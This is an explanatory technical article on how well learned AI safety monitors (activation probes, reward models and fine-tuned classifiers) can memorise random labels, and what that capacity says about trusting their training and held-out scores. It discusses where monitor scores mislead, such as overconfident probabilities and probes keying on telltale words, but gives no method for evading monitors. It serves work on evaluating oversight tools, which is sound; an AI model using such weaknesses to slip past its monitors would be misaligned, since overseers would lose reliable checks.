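# Random-label capacity as a check on learned safety monitors

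## Learned safety monitors and the random-label experiment

A safety monitor is a trained model that scores another AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states for danger or misbehaviour. AI companies run monitors on live traffic. For example, automated classifiers check every user request to the Claude Fable models, and the system either blocks a flagged request or passes it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

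People train a safety monitor by collecting examples, labelling them harmful or harmless, and adjusting a model until its scores match the labels. A model with enough adjustable numbers can match them by memorizing the label of each example, without learning what makes a request harmful. Researchers can measure how much a training procedure allows this kind of memorization by replacing every label with a coin flip, training again in exactly the same way, and calculating the fraction of coin flips the new model reproduces. That training accuracy is the procedure's random-label fit. Its capacity, more generally, is how many arbitrary labellings it can fit. How much either number should affect trust in a monitor depends on what kind of monitor it is and which of its scores people rely on.

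### Three kinds of monitor

Activation probes are the kind of monitor that takes the least compute to run. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe takes these vectors as input. The simplest design multiplies them by a vector of learned weights, averages over the tokens and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Training changes the probe's weights but not the language model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to spot conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. Because the language model computes the activations anyway, running their probes took about a millionth of the compute needed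 for language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes a system that runs a misuse mitigation instead of continuing the answer whenever the probe's score passes the threshold. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Some probes are more complex than a single vector of weights. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, by Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), describes one with a running memory that updates at every token. They trained its roughly 350,000 parameters on more than a million labelled stretches of conversation and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the benign conversations in their validation data.

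A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number for how good the response is. Its labels are comparisons: for each prompt, a person or another AI system has picked the better of two responses. The usual training formula, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) sets out, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

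If a reward model scores response A 2 points higher than B, it gives A an 88% chance of being the preferred one. Training raises this probability for the responses labellers preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on score differences and concludes that a raw score means little by itself. One has to test the model on comparisons it did not train on. Reward models can be very large. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is a language model of 72 billion parameters with a linear output on top. Another model is trained to produce whatever the reward model rates highly, so a scoring mistake affects more than one answer.

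The third kind is a text classifier made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues made some to compare with their probes. They replaced the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear classifier and retrained the whole model. The main classifier in the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) instead writes its verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe) as text. It was trained on more than 1.19 million labelled samples and comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A second version scores a response token by token, so that a system can cut the response off partway. The team also used the classifier's verdicts as a training signal for another model, so a text classifier can also serve as a reward model.

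### Training scores, test scores and memorization

Developers train a monitor on part of their labelled data, the training data, and keep the rest as held-out data. They often split the held-out data into a validation set for choosing thresholds and designs and a test set for the final score. Deployment data, the inputs a monitor processes in use, usually has no labels and may differ from all of these. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between their three sets, and their test set included some kinds of input, such as very long documents, that the training set lacked. McKenzie and colleagues trained on conversations generated by GPT-4o and tested mostly on text from people, including medical records and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

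The generalization gap is the error on new data from the same source minus the error on the training data. A monitor with no gap can still fail in deployment if the data there comes from a different source.

AUROC is the usual summary for monitors that output a score. It is the chance that a random positive (a harmful request, say) scores above a random negative. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC ignores the threshold, so it can make a monitor look better than it is when false alarms must be rare. McKenzie and colleagues' chosen design averaged more than 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, their best probe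 caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

Many researchers have confused memorization with overfitting. In *SoK*, a review of the subject, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) distinguish the two using a definition from Vitaly Feldman. He defines memorization of a training example as the difference between how well models do on it when the training set includes it and how well they do when it doesn't. A model overfits when it does worse on new data than on the training data because it has fitted chance patterns in the training sample.

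Suppose a team trains a text classifier on 100 requests. One asks for ransomware in slang that no other request uses. Another asks for a bread recipe, but an annotator marked it harmful by mistake. The classifier catches the ransomware request only if that request is in the training set, which means it has memorized the request. This does no damage, since the classifier will probably also catch the next user who writes in the same slang. The classifier also has to memorize the bread recipe to flag it, but it then starts flagging other people's bread recipes. If the classifier matches the labels on all 100 training requests and gets 93 out of 100 new ones right, the gap is seven percentage points, and the part of that gap caused by memorizing accidents like the mislabeled recipe is overfitting.

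Usynin and colleagues point out that training statistics cannot distinguish useful unusual examples from mislabelled ones. Mislabelled examples are not rare in monitor data. The Qwen team, which labelled many of its examples by a vote among its own models, acknowledges that some label noise remained. To reduce it, the team split the data in half and used models trained on one half to correct the labels in the other, because a model checking its own training examples would tend to reproduce the labels it had memorized.

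When a coin flip determines each label, a model can't learn to predict it from other examples. The model guesses the labels of unseen examples correctly half the time, so any training accuracy beyond 50% is memorization.

### The experiment of Zhang and colleagues

The best-known random-label experiment studied generalization, not safety. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) asked why large neural networks do well on new data when they have far more parameters than training examples. They borrowed their method from randomization tests in statistics. They trained a standard network on the real data, trained the same architecture on a copy in which random labels replaced the true ones, and compared the results.

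The experiment used two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. The networks were Inception, AlexNet and plain multilayer perceptrons, all image classifiers of the time. The figures below are the percentages of images classified correctly with every explicit safeguard against overfitting switched off.

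| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

On CIFAR-10, the networks fitted random labels essentially as well as true ones. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95% of more than a million random labels without any retuning. Training took longer, but only by a small constant factor. When only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and their test error rose steadily towards chance level as that fraction grew.

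They also scrambled the pixels of each image in a different random order in one version, and replaced the pixels with random noise in another. The network still reached zero training error, and it started to fit the data sooner than it had with real photographs and random labels. The team guessed that this was because scrambled images lie further apart from one another than photographs of similar things do, which makes it easier to give each one its own label.

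In the table, the small Inception network has a generalization gap of about 14 points with true labels and about 90 with random labels. The architecture, size, training algorithm and settings were the same in both cases. A theory of generalization that refers only to those factors therefore cannot explain why the gap was small with true labels.

Standard guarantees of the time bound the error on new data by the training error plus a penalty for capacity. One common penalty, Rademacher complexity, measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. For networks that fit them perfectly, the penalty is at its maximum and the bound guarantees nothing. Another approach, uniform stability, measures how sensitive a training algorithm is to replacing a single example. It ignores the labels, so it also cannot distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones. Zhang and colleagues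 also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples described by d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 at the image size they used, that is about 102,000 weights, while their small Inception network had 1.65 million.

Standard training safeguards had mixed effects on random-label fitting. On ImageNet, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random labels with both dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). But on CIFAR-10, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels, though it still learned the true ones and scored slightly better on the test images than it did without the penalty. Random-label fit therefore depends on the whole training procedure, including its settings, and cannot be inferred from the architecture alone.

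The authors later restated their case in *Communications of the ACM* under the title *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. A companion commentary, *Technical Perspective*, asked why today's deep networks don't overfit to their training data.

### What a good score still shows

To apply the experiment to a monitor, researchers replace its training labels with random ones. For a probe or a text classifier, a coin flip determines whether each training example is labeled harmful. For a reward model, it determines which of the two responses is labeled preferred. If the training procedure can fit these random labels, what does the real monitor's good score still show?

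If the score comes from the training data, it shows very little, because the procedure would have produced the same score for any labels. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) interpreted Zhang and colleagues' work as showing that a network's training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about its performance on unseen examples.

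A held-out score is much better evidence than a training score that a monitor has learned more than its training labels. The small Inception network could memorize 50,000 arbitrary labels, but it also classified 86% of new photographs correctly, which memorization alone could not explain. High random-label fit therefore doesn't prove that a monitor has memorized its real labels. It does remove one reason to think that it hasn't, so the judgment depends entirely on how many held-out examples there are, how independent they are of the training set, and how closely they resemble the inputs the monitor will receive in use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a sufficiently expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, and they suspect that small test sets are responsible for the worst cases.

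If a procedure barely beats chance when fitting random labels but fits 99% of the real ones, then the real labels follow some pattern that the procedure found, though that pattern may not be harm. When McKenzie and colleagues first had GPT-4o write training examples, the high-stakes and low-stakes ones differed too much in particular words, and the team had to filter out examples that could be classified by words like "trivial". A probe that had learned those words would have scored well on held-out examples from the same generator, and its random-label fit would not have revealed the problem.

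Monitors may not behave like the image classifiers of 2016. The small Inception network had 33 parameters for each training image. The largest Qwen3Guard model has roughly 6,700 for each training sample, while the probe of Alfano and colleagues has at most about one for every three labels. The number of passes through the training set also matters. Zhang and colleagues observed that their networks began to fit random labels only after several passes, whereas the *Nemotron-Cascade* reward model made a single pass because longer training gave worse results. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for 1,000 passes and saw little or no overfitting on validation data. This is reassuring about those probes on those labels, but it does not measure how many random labels they could have fitted.

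Researchers use random labels for three purposes, and a result for one does not serve the others. To measure training fit, they retrain the monitor on labels assigned by coin flip and record its accuracy on the training examples, which shows how much the procedure can memorize. To test a held-out score, they retrain the monitor on shuffled labels and score it on held-out data, which shows what the evaluation yields when there is nothing to learn. To derive an error bound, they put the average fit to random labels into a theorem that limits, with a stated probability, how far the error on new data from the same source can exceed the training error.

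## How many random labels a linear probe can fit

How well a linear probe can fit random labels depends mostly on how many weights it has and how many examples its developers trained it on, so much of the answer can be calculated without training a probe. The simplest probe flags an input if the weighted sum of its activations is positive. Each training example is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the weights define a hyperplane (a flat boundary) through the origin. The probe matches every label if all the harmful points lie on one side of the hyperplane and all the harmless ones on the other. Labels are linearly separable if some hyperplane divides the points this way.

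### Cover's counting theorem

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the separable labellings exactly. Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, restate the result. With two classes, P points have 2^P possible labellings. Suppose the points are in general position in N dimensions, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of separable labellings then depends only on P and N. Dividing it by 2^P gives the probability that a hyperplane through the origin can reproduce P coin flips:

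Pr(separable) = 2^(1−P) × Σ (P−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to N−1

For example, for three points in a plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees from the origin, the formula gives (1 + 2)/4, so six of the eight labellings are separable. The remaining two give both outer points one label and the middle point the opposite label. They fail because any half-plane that contains the outer points also contains the middle one.

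Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the enlarged set. It extends to two if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so if C(P, N) is the number of separable labellings of P points in N dimensions, C(P, N−1) of them extend to two. Therefore C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1), and applying this rule repeatedly produces the sum.

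The sum is also the probability of getting at most N−1 heads in P−1 tosses of a fair coin. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, has 3,584 weights, one for each number in an activation vector. With 7,000 training examples there are 6,999 tosses, which give 3,499.5 heads on average with a standard deviation of about 42. The limit of 3,583 heads is two standard deviations above the average, so the probability that the probe can fit random labels perfectly is about 98%. With 7,168 examples, exactly two per weight, it is 50%. With 7,400, about 6% more than 7,000, it is about 0.35%.

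The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For hyperplanes through the origin, it equals N, so this probe can fit any labels on 3,584 examples in general position.

General position is a weak condition, and points drawn at random from a distribution that covers the whole space satisfy it with probability 1. Monitor data can still violate it. If the same request appears twice in the training set with opposite random labels, no probe can match both. Activations may also never vary along some directions, in which case the number of independent directions (the rank of the data) replaces N in the count, as *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues, 2022) points out.

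### Separable labels and the probabilities a probe reports

Developers often train probes by logistic regression, which looks for the weights that make the training labels as probable as possible. If the labels are separable, no such weights exist, because scaling up any weights that separate the labels makes them more probable. Suppose a probe puts every training example on the correct side and gives one harmful example a 0.90 probability of being harmful. Doubling all the weights raises that probability to 0.99 and moves every other example's probability closer to its label. Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the weights keep growing for as long as training continues, and the reported probabilities drift towards 0 and 1. This happens with random labels as well as real ones, provided they are separable.

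Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when a finite solution exists for inputs with a Gaussian distribution. Their result matches Cover's threshold of two examples per weight for fair coin flips. It also covers unbalanced labels, which matter here because harmful examples can be much rarer than harmless ones. If 90% of the labels belong to one class, the threshold rises to about 3.9 examples per weight, or from 7,168 to about 14,000 examples for the 3,584-weight probe. Random labels that keep a 90/10 split are therefore easier to fit perfectly than fair coin flips. They also need a different baseline, since a probe that always predicts "harmless" gets 90% of them right.

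Labels that depend on the inputs are easier to separate than random ones, and the stronger the dependence, the more examples it takes before separation fails. In simulations with 4,000 examples, Candès and Sur found that the change from separable to inseparable occurred at the point given by their formula. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result from Gaussian inputs to the wider family of elliptical distributions, and from logistic regression to similar models.

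A finite solution can also be badly overconfident. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples and 800 weights, or five examples per weight, which statisticians often treat as reasonably safe. In one simulation, the fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large on average. An input with a true probability of 90% would then typically get a predicted probability of about 96%.

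Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which of two inputs scores higher, so an overconfident probe can still have an excellent AUROC. But if a team treats the probe's score as a probability and flags everything above 0.95 in order to act only when it is 95% sure, it will flag many inputs that deserve less certainty. If the training data are separable and there is no penalty on the weights, the score also depends heavily on when the team stopped training.

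### Rademacher complexity and its error bound

Cover's theorem deals only with perfect fits. Rademacher complexity also measures partial ones. Give each of P examples a random sign εᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let f(xᵢ) be a classifier's answer, also +1 or −1. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, define the empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F of classifiers on those examples as

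R̂(F) = the average, over random signs, of the largest value that (1/P) Σ εᵢ f(xᵢ) takes for any f in F

Each product is +1 where the classifier matches the sign and −1 where it doesn't, so a classifier that matches a fraction a of the signs scores a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. The complexity is therefore 2a − 1, where a is the random-label accuracy of the best classifier in the class, averaged over many sets of coin flips. The complexity is 1 for a class that can fit any labels and close to 0 for a class that can do little better than guess.

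The error bound holds for every classifier in the class at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + R(F) + √(ln(1/δ) / P)

Here R(F) is the average of R̂(F) over possible training sets, and the new data must come from the same source as the training data. Suppose a probe makes 2% errors on 10,000 training examples, and the best classifier in its class can fit 60% of random labels. With 95% confidence, the probe's error on new data is at most 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.017, or about 24%. If the class could fit 75% of random labels, the limit would be about 54%, which is worse than guessing on balanced data. Once a reaches 0.75, the bound is above 50% even for a probe with no training errors, and at a = 1 it exceeds 100%.

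Abbara and colleagues give an informal reason for using random labels to bound the generalization gap. On random labels, the error on new data is 50%, so a probe with training accuracy a has a gap of a − ½. It seems reasonable to expect a smaller gap on a real task, which has something to learn. The theorem's bound is 2a − 1, twice as large.

Bounds based on the VC dimension don't depend on the particular examples and tend to be looser. With the version Pastore and colleagues give, a 3,584-weight probe with no training errors would need roughly 820,000 examples before the bound fell below 50%.

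### What least squares actually fits

In the error bound, a is the accuracy of the best classifier in the class, which training may not find. A developer who trains a probe on coin-flip labels and gets 60% accuracy therefore knows only that a is at least 60%. Least squares is simple enough to show how large the gap between a and the trained probe's accuracy can be. It chooses the weights that minimise the squared difference between the probe's outputs and labels of +1 or −1.

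Least-squares outputs are weighted sums of the training labels. The output for example i is Σ Hᵢⱼ yⱼ, where yⱼ is the label of example j and the matrix H depends only on the activations. H projects the P labels onto an N-dimensional space (assuming that P is at least N and that the activations have full rank), and this has two consequences:

1. The diagonal entries of H add up to N. On average, then, an example's own label enters its own output with weight h = N/P.
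2. The squares of the entries in row i add up to Hᵢᵢ. If every example has about the average weight h, the squares of the other entries in the row add up to h − h², or h(1 − h).

When the labels are coin flips, each output is therefore h times the example's own label, plus a sum of many small random contributions with mean 0 and variance h(1 − h). That sum is roughly normal. The output has the wrong sign only if the random part pushes against the label by more than h, so

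random-label accuracy ≈ Φ(h / √(h(1 − h))) = Φ(√(h / (1 − h)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the 3,584-weight probe the two calculations compare as follows.

| Training examples | Chance that some weights fit every coin flip | Coin flips that least squares fits |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 100% | 100% |
| 7,000 | 98% | 85% |
| 7,168 | 50% | 84% |
| 7,400 | 0.35% | 83% |
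| 20,000 | practically 0 | 68% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 58% |

At 7,000 examples, weights that fit every label almost certainly exist, but least squares still gets 15% of the labels wrong because it minimises squared error, not the number of mistakes. Logistic regression with no penalty would find a perfect fit if it ran for long enough. The least-squares column, which falls smoothly where the chance of a perfect fit drops sharply, is probably the better guide to what a developer will see in an experiment.

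Gerace and colleagues provide good support for the role of h. They proved that the least-squares training loss on random labels approaches ½(1 − N/P) for data from any mixture of Gaussian clouds, however correlated the inputs are. They got the same curve from standard image collections after passing the images through fixed transformations. The derivation above implies the same loss. The accuracy formula is an approximation because it also assumes that no example has an unusually large influence on its own output. A few very long or strange conversations could make it inaccurate.

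Cover's count also limits how accurately any linear probe can fit random labels beyond the threshold. Only a small fraction of all labellings are separable there, and each separable one is close to a limited number of others. Multiplying the number of separable labellings by the number close to each gives an upper bound on how many labellings a probe can approximately fit. Except with negligible probability, no choice of weights matches more than about 94% of random labels at 20,000 examples, or 77% at 100,000.

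The a in the error bound is therefore between 68% and 94% at 20,000 examples. If a team used the 68% it measured with least squares, the error limit for a probe with no training errors would be 37%. With the 94% ceiling, the limit would be 89%. The 37% limit isn't a guarantee, because the theorem has to cover weights that the team's training procedure would never produce. Other guarantees avoid this requirement by mixing randomly labelled examples into the training data.

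### Why the effective dimension is usually smaller

The analysis so far assumes that all 3,584 weights are equally available, which is rarely true. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) warn in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a probe's results depend on the regularisation, the optimiser and when training stops. These choices also affect how many random labels a probe fits, most of all when activations vary much more along some directions than others.

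Ridge regularisation adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. In least squares, this shrinks the fit along each independent direction of the activations by a factor s/(s + λ), where s is the variance along that direction. The sum of these factors is the probe's effective dimension. With λ = 0, every factor is 1 and the sum is N. Suppose 100 directions have variance 1, the other 3,484 have variance 0.001, and λ is 0.1. The high-variance directions contribute about 90.9 and the others about 34.5, so the effective dimension is about 125. Extending the least-squares calculation gives a random-label accuracy of about 54% at 20,000 examples, down from 68% with λ = 0.

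This drop requires both the penalty and the unevenness. Candès and Sur note that multiplying the inputs by any invertible matrix leaves separability unchanged, so correlated activations alone do not reduce what an unpenalised probe can fit. A large weight can compensate for a weak direction. A penalty alone also has little effect. If all 3,584 directions were equally strong, ridge would shrink every output by a similar amount and leave most of the signs unchanged. Even an enormous penalty would then lower the accuracy at 20,000 examples only from 68% to 66%.

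Early stopping works in much the same way, because gradient descent fits the strong directions first. In the extreme case, training stops after one step from zero weights, and the weights point along the difference between the summed activations of the two classes. A calculation like the one for least squares gives this probe a random-label accuracy of about Φ(√(D/P)). Here D is the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. D equals N when all directions are equally strong and is much smaller when a few dominate.

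Chun and colleagues measured a participation ratio of only about 10 in Ministral 3 8B, a small reasoning model, while it worked through logic puzzles. With D = 10 and 7,168 examples, the one-step probe would fit only 51% or 52% of coin-flip labels, compared with 84% for full least squares on the same activations. We can't assume that the figure of 10 holds for a safety monitor, because it comes from a few hundred puzzles in a single format, and ordinary user traffic presumably varies in many more ways.

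Requiring a margin also reduces capacity. Some procedures, such as support vector machines, try to keep every example at least a certain distance from the boundary, which is possible for far fewer labellings. Elizabeth Gardner derived a formula for capacity with a margin in the 1980s. For Gaussian inputs, requiring every example to lie at least one standard deviation from the boundary cuts the capacity from 2 examples per weight to about 0.52. The 3,584-weight probe could then fit random labels on only about 1,860 examples. Limiting the size of the weights has a related effect. For linear scores, Abbara and colleagues calculate a Rademacher complexity proportional to the length of the weight vector, so halving the permitted length halves the complexity.

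Two teams could therefore train probes with 3,584 weights on the same 7,000 randomly labeled examples, and one probe could fit every label while the other did barely better than chance.

### When the true labels are separable

Real labels are often separable too. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training logistic probes with a ridge penalty chosen on validation data. The researchers also tested how often an almost unpenalised linear classifier could fit the true labels perfectly, using six public datasets and the activations at each of 28 layers of a language model. For each of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer, they trained support vector machines with three very weak penalties, and they counted the combination as separable if any of the three made no training errors. Of these, 152 (90.5%) were separable.

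The table below lists these counts alongside the accuracy of the team's ridge probes on held-out data, averaged over layers. The team reports the separability results without naming the language model. The accuracies are for the two 28-layer models in the study.

| Dataset | Separable layers, of 28 | Held-out accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Held-out accuracy, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 28 | 87.5% | 85.1% |
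| Cities | 26 | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| STSA | 26 | 90.1% | 89.2% |
| HateXplain | 26 | 73.0% | 71.8% |
| Common | 24 | 69.6% | 69.5% |
| CounterFact | 22 | 71.3% | 71.2% |

Gao and colleagues treat the counts as a diagnostic and not as proof, since many training runs ended with warnings that they had not converged. The true count is more likely to be above 152 than below it, because a run that stopped early may have missed a solution, but a classifier with no training errors has separated the data even if it did not converge.

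Separability is a poor predictor of performance on new data. HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset and the closest of the six to a safety monitor's task, has as many separable layers as Cities, but its held-out accuracy is about 18 points lower. On Common, a linear probe could fit the training data perfectly at 24 of the 28 layers, yet the probes still got about three in ten held-out examples wrong.

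Gao and colleagues say that researchers who train probes on language models often have about as many dimensions as labelled examples, or more. Cover's theorem implies that in that range a hyperplane could almost certainly fit random labels too, so fitting the true labels reveals almost nothing about them. The obvious control is to check whether shuffled labels are also separable.

Separability means much more when there is more data. If 3,584 weights separated 20,000 balanced examples, chance could not explain this, because Cover's limit would be about 90 standard deviations away. The labels would have to follow some pattern in the activations, though that pattern could still reflect a telltale word rather than harm.

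We can also get more out of a small dataset by finding how few dimensions a probe needs to separate the labels. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, extend Cover's notion of capacity from single points to whole clouds of activations. Their measure depends on the smallest random subspace in which a hyperplane can still separate the clouds. For 7,000 single points with coin-flip labels, that subspace has about 3,500 dimensions. If the true labels were still separable in a random subspace of 200 dimensions, memorization could not explain it.

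Chun and colleagues applied a version of this measure to the logic puzzles and compared it with ordinary probes. The separability of an intermediate answer rose sharply just before the model wrote that answer down, then fell back, while the trained probes' accuracy stayed high long afterwards.

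## How much fine-tuned monitors can memorize

Cover's count works for a linear probe because the activations stay fixed while the probe trains. Fine-tuning changes the language model's activations, so there is no fixed set of points for a hyperplane to divide. Researchers instead measure a fine-tuned model's capacity in bits, by training the model on random data and working out how much of the data it has stored.

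### Measuring memorization in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits, so each sequence has an entropy of 704 bits. Without information about the particular sequences, no code can store them in fewer than 704 bits each on average.

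A trained model does contain such information. If it assigns a sequence the probability p, a compression program can use its predictions to write the sequence in about −log₂ p bits, which is the code length. The difference is what the model has memorized:

memorized bits = 704 − code length

Suppose the trained model gives every correct token a probability of ½. The code length is then 64 bits, one per token, and the model has memorized 640 bits of the sequence. This calculation cleanly measures memorization only when the data is random. A model can shorten the code for an English sentence by learning English, but nothing in one random sequence helps it predict another.

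Morris and colleagues repeated the measurement with more and more sequences. The models memorized small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size the total number of bits memorized stopped growing. The team took this plateau as the model's capacity, which was between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that would store the most.

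### What LoRA adapters can hold

A team can fine-tune a monitor with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the language model and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. For an m by n weight matrix W, LoRA trains an m by r matrix B and an r by n matrix A, where r is the adapter's rank. The model then uses W + cBA in place of W, where c is a fixed scale. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 2,000 and a rank-16 adapter has 32,000.

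*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the same measurement to adapters. Its longest runs used a language model with only 2.2 million parameters. Like other transformers, the model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. An adapter can modify either kind or both. The table gives memorized bits per trainable parameter after a short and a long training run.

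| What training updates | Trainable parameters | After 16,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, both kinds of layer | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, MLP layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Rank-3 adapter, both kinds of layer | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
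| Rank-1 adapter, both kinds of layer | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

Each parameter of the rank-16 adapter stored about 40% more than each parameter of the rank-1 adapter, so capacity grew faster than the number of parameters. Among the three adapters of nearly equal size, the one on the MLP layers stored 50% more per parameter than the one on the attention layers. Longer training raised every figure, and the last doubling of the training time still added 2 to 7%.

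The team also trained a rank-1 adapter with 550,000 parameters on the open language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. After 16,000 steps it had stored 98% of the information in 800 sequences, but only 54% of the information in 3,200, or 2.22 bits per parameter. Training four times as long raised this to 2.53. A rank-1 adapter on the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 2.00 bits per parameter. Placement mattered much more here than on the small model. About 400,000 parameters on the MLP layers stored 2.27 bits each, while a similar number on the attention layers stored 0.53. The attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate, so better tuning might narrow that gap.

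An adapter can apparently memorize even when the underlying model knows no language. Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a network with random weights and let training adjust the overall scale of its outputs. The adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on a pretrained model with the same adjustment.

### From bits to labels

Suppose a team uses the 550,000-parameter adapter to turn Qwen2.5-0.5B into a monitor. At 2.2 bits per parameter, the adapter can hold about 1.2 million bits. A training set of 50,000 binary labels carries at most 50,000 bits, or about 4% of that capacity. If only one label in ten is "harmful", the labels carry about 23,500 bits, because guessing "harmless" is right 90% of the time.

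Full fine-tuning gives a monitor far more capacity to memorize labels. The smallest Qwen3Guard classifier has 0.6 billion parameters. The labels for its roughly 1.2 million training samples, each one of three possible verdicts, contain at most 1.9 million bits. At 3.5 bits per parameter, the model could store about 2 billion bits, although Morris and colleagues measured that rate only on much smaller models. Reward models can be even larger, but how much they memorize from preference data is a separate question.

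Memorization measured in bits on token sequences does not convert directly into a number of memorized labels. A model can recognise a random sequence from its first few tokens and then reproduce the rest, so recognising it once yields hundreds of bits. To reproduce a coin-flip label, a monitor has to distinguish one training request from all the others, which yields only one bit.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a much lower capacity for random labels. They trained transformers with about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters on inputs of four random tokens, each with one random label out of 115 possibilities. They measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of Morris and colleagues' figure. The capacity needed to recognise each input may be part of the reason, but Song and Ye also used tiny models, heavy weight decay and dropout, any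 of which could lower the figure. At 0.785 bits per parameter, the adapter in the example could still hold about 430,000 bits, more than eight times the information in the labels.

Recognizing individual requests may also take less of a real monitor's capacity, because a language model's activations already differ from one request to the next. This is why a linear probe can fit about two coin-flip labels per weight. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) trained classifiers on real labels and added a single linear layer that learned random labels from the classifiers' internal features. The layer reached high accuracy on the random labels even though nobody had trained the features for that purpose, so the features must have contained enough information to identify individual examples.

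*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) argues that low rank limits memorization, because a rank-r update to a d by k matrix cannot fit every possible labelling of more than r(d + k − r) examples. For a rank-1 update to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the limit is 1,999. But an adapter usually modifies many matrices. If their limits add up, which is only a rough guide, the limit for the 550,000-parameter adapter is also close to 550,000. Steele also treats the bound as qualitative for classifiers, since a classifier only has to put each example on the right side of a boundary and doesn't have to match an exact output.

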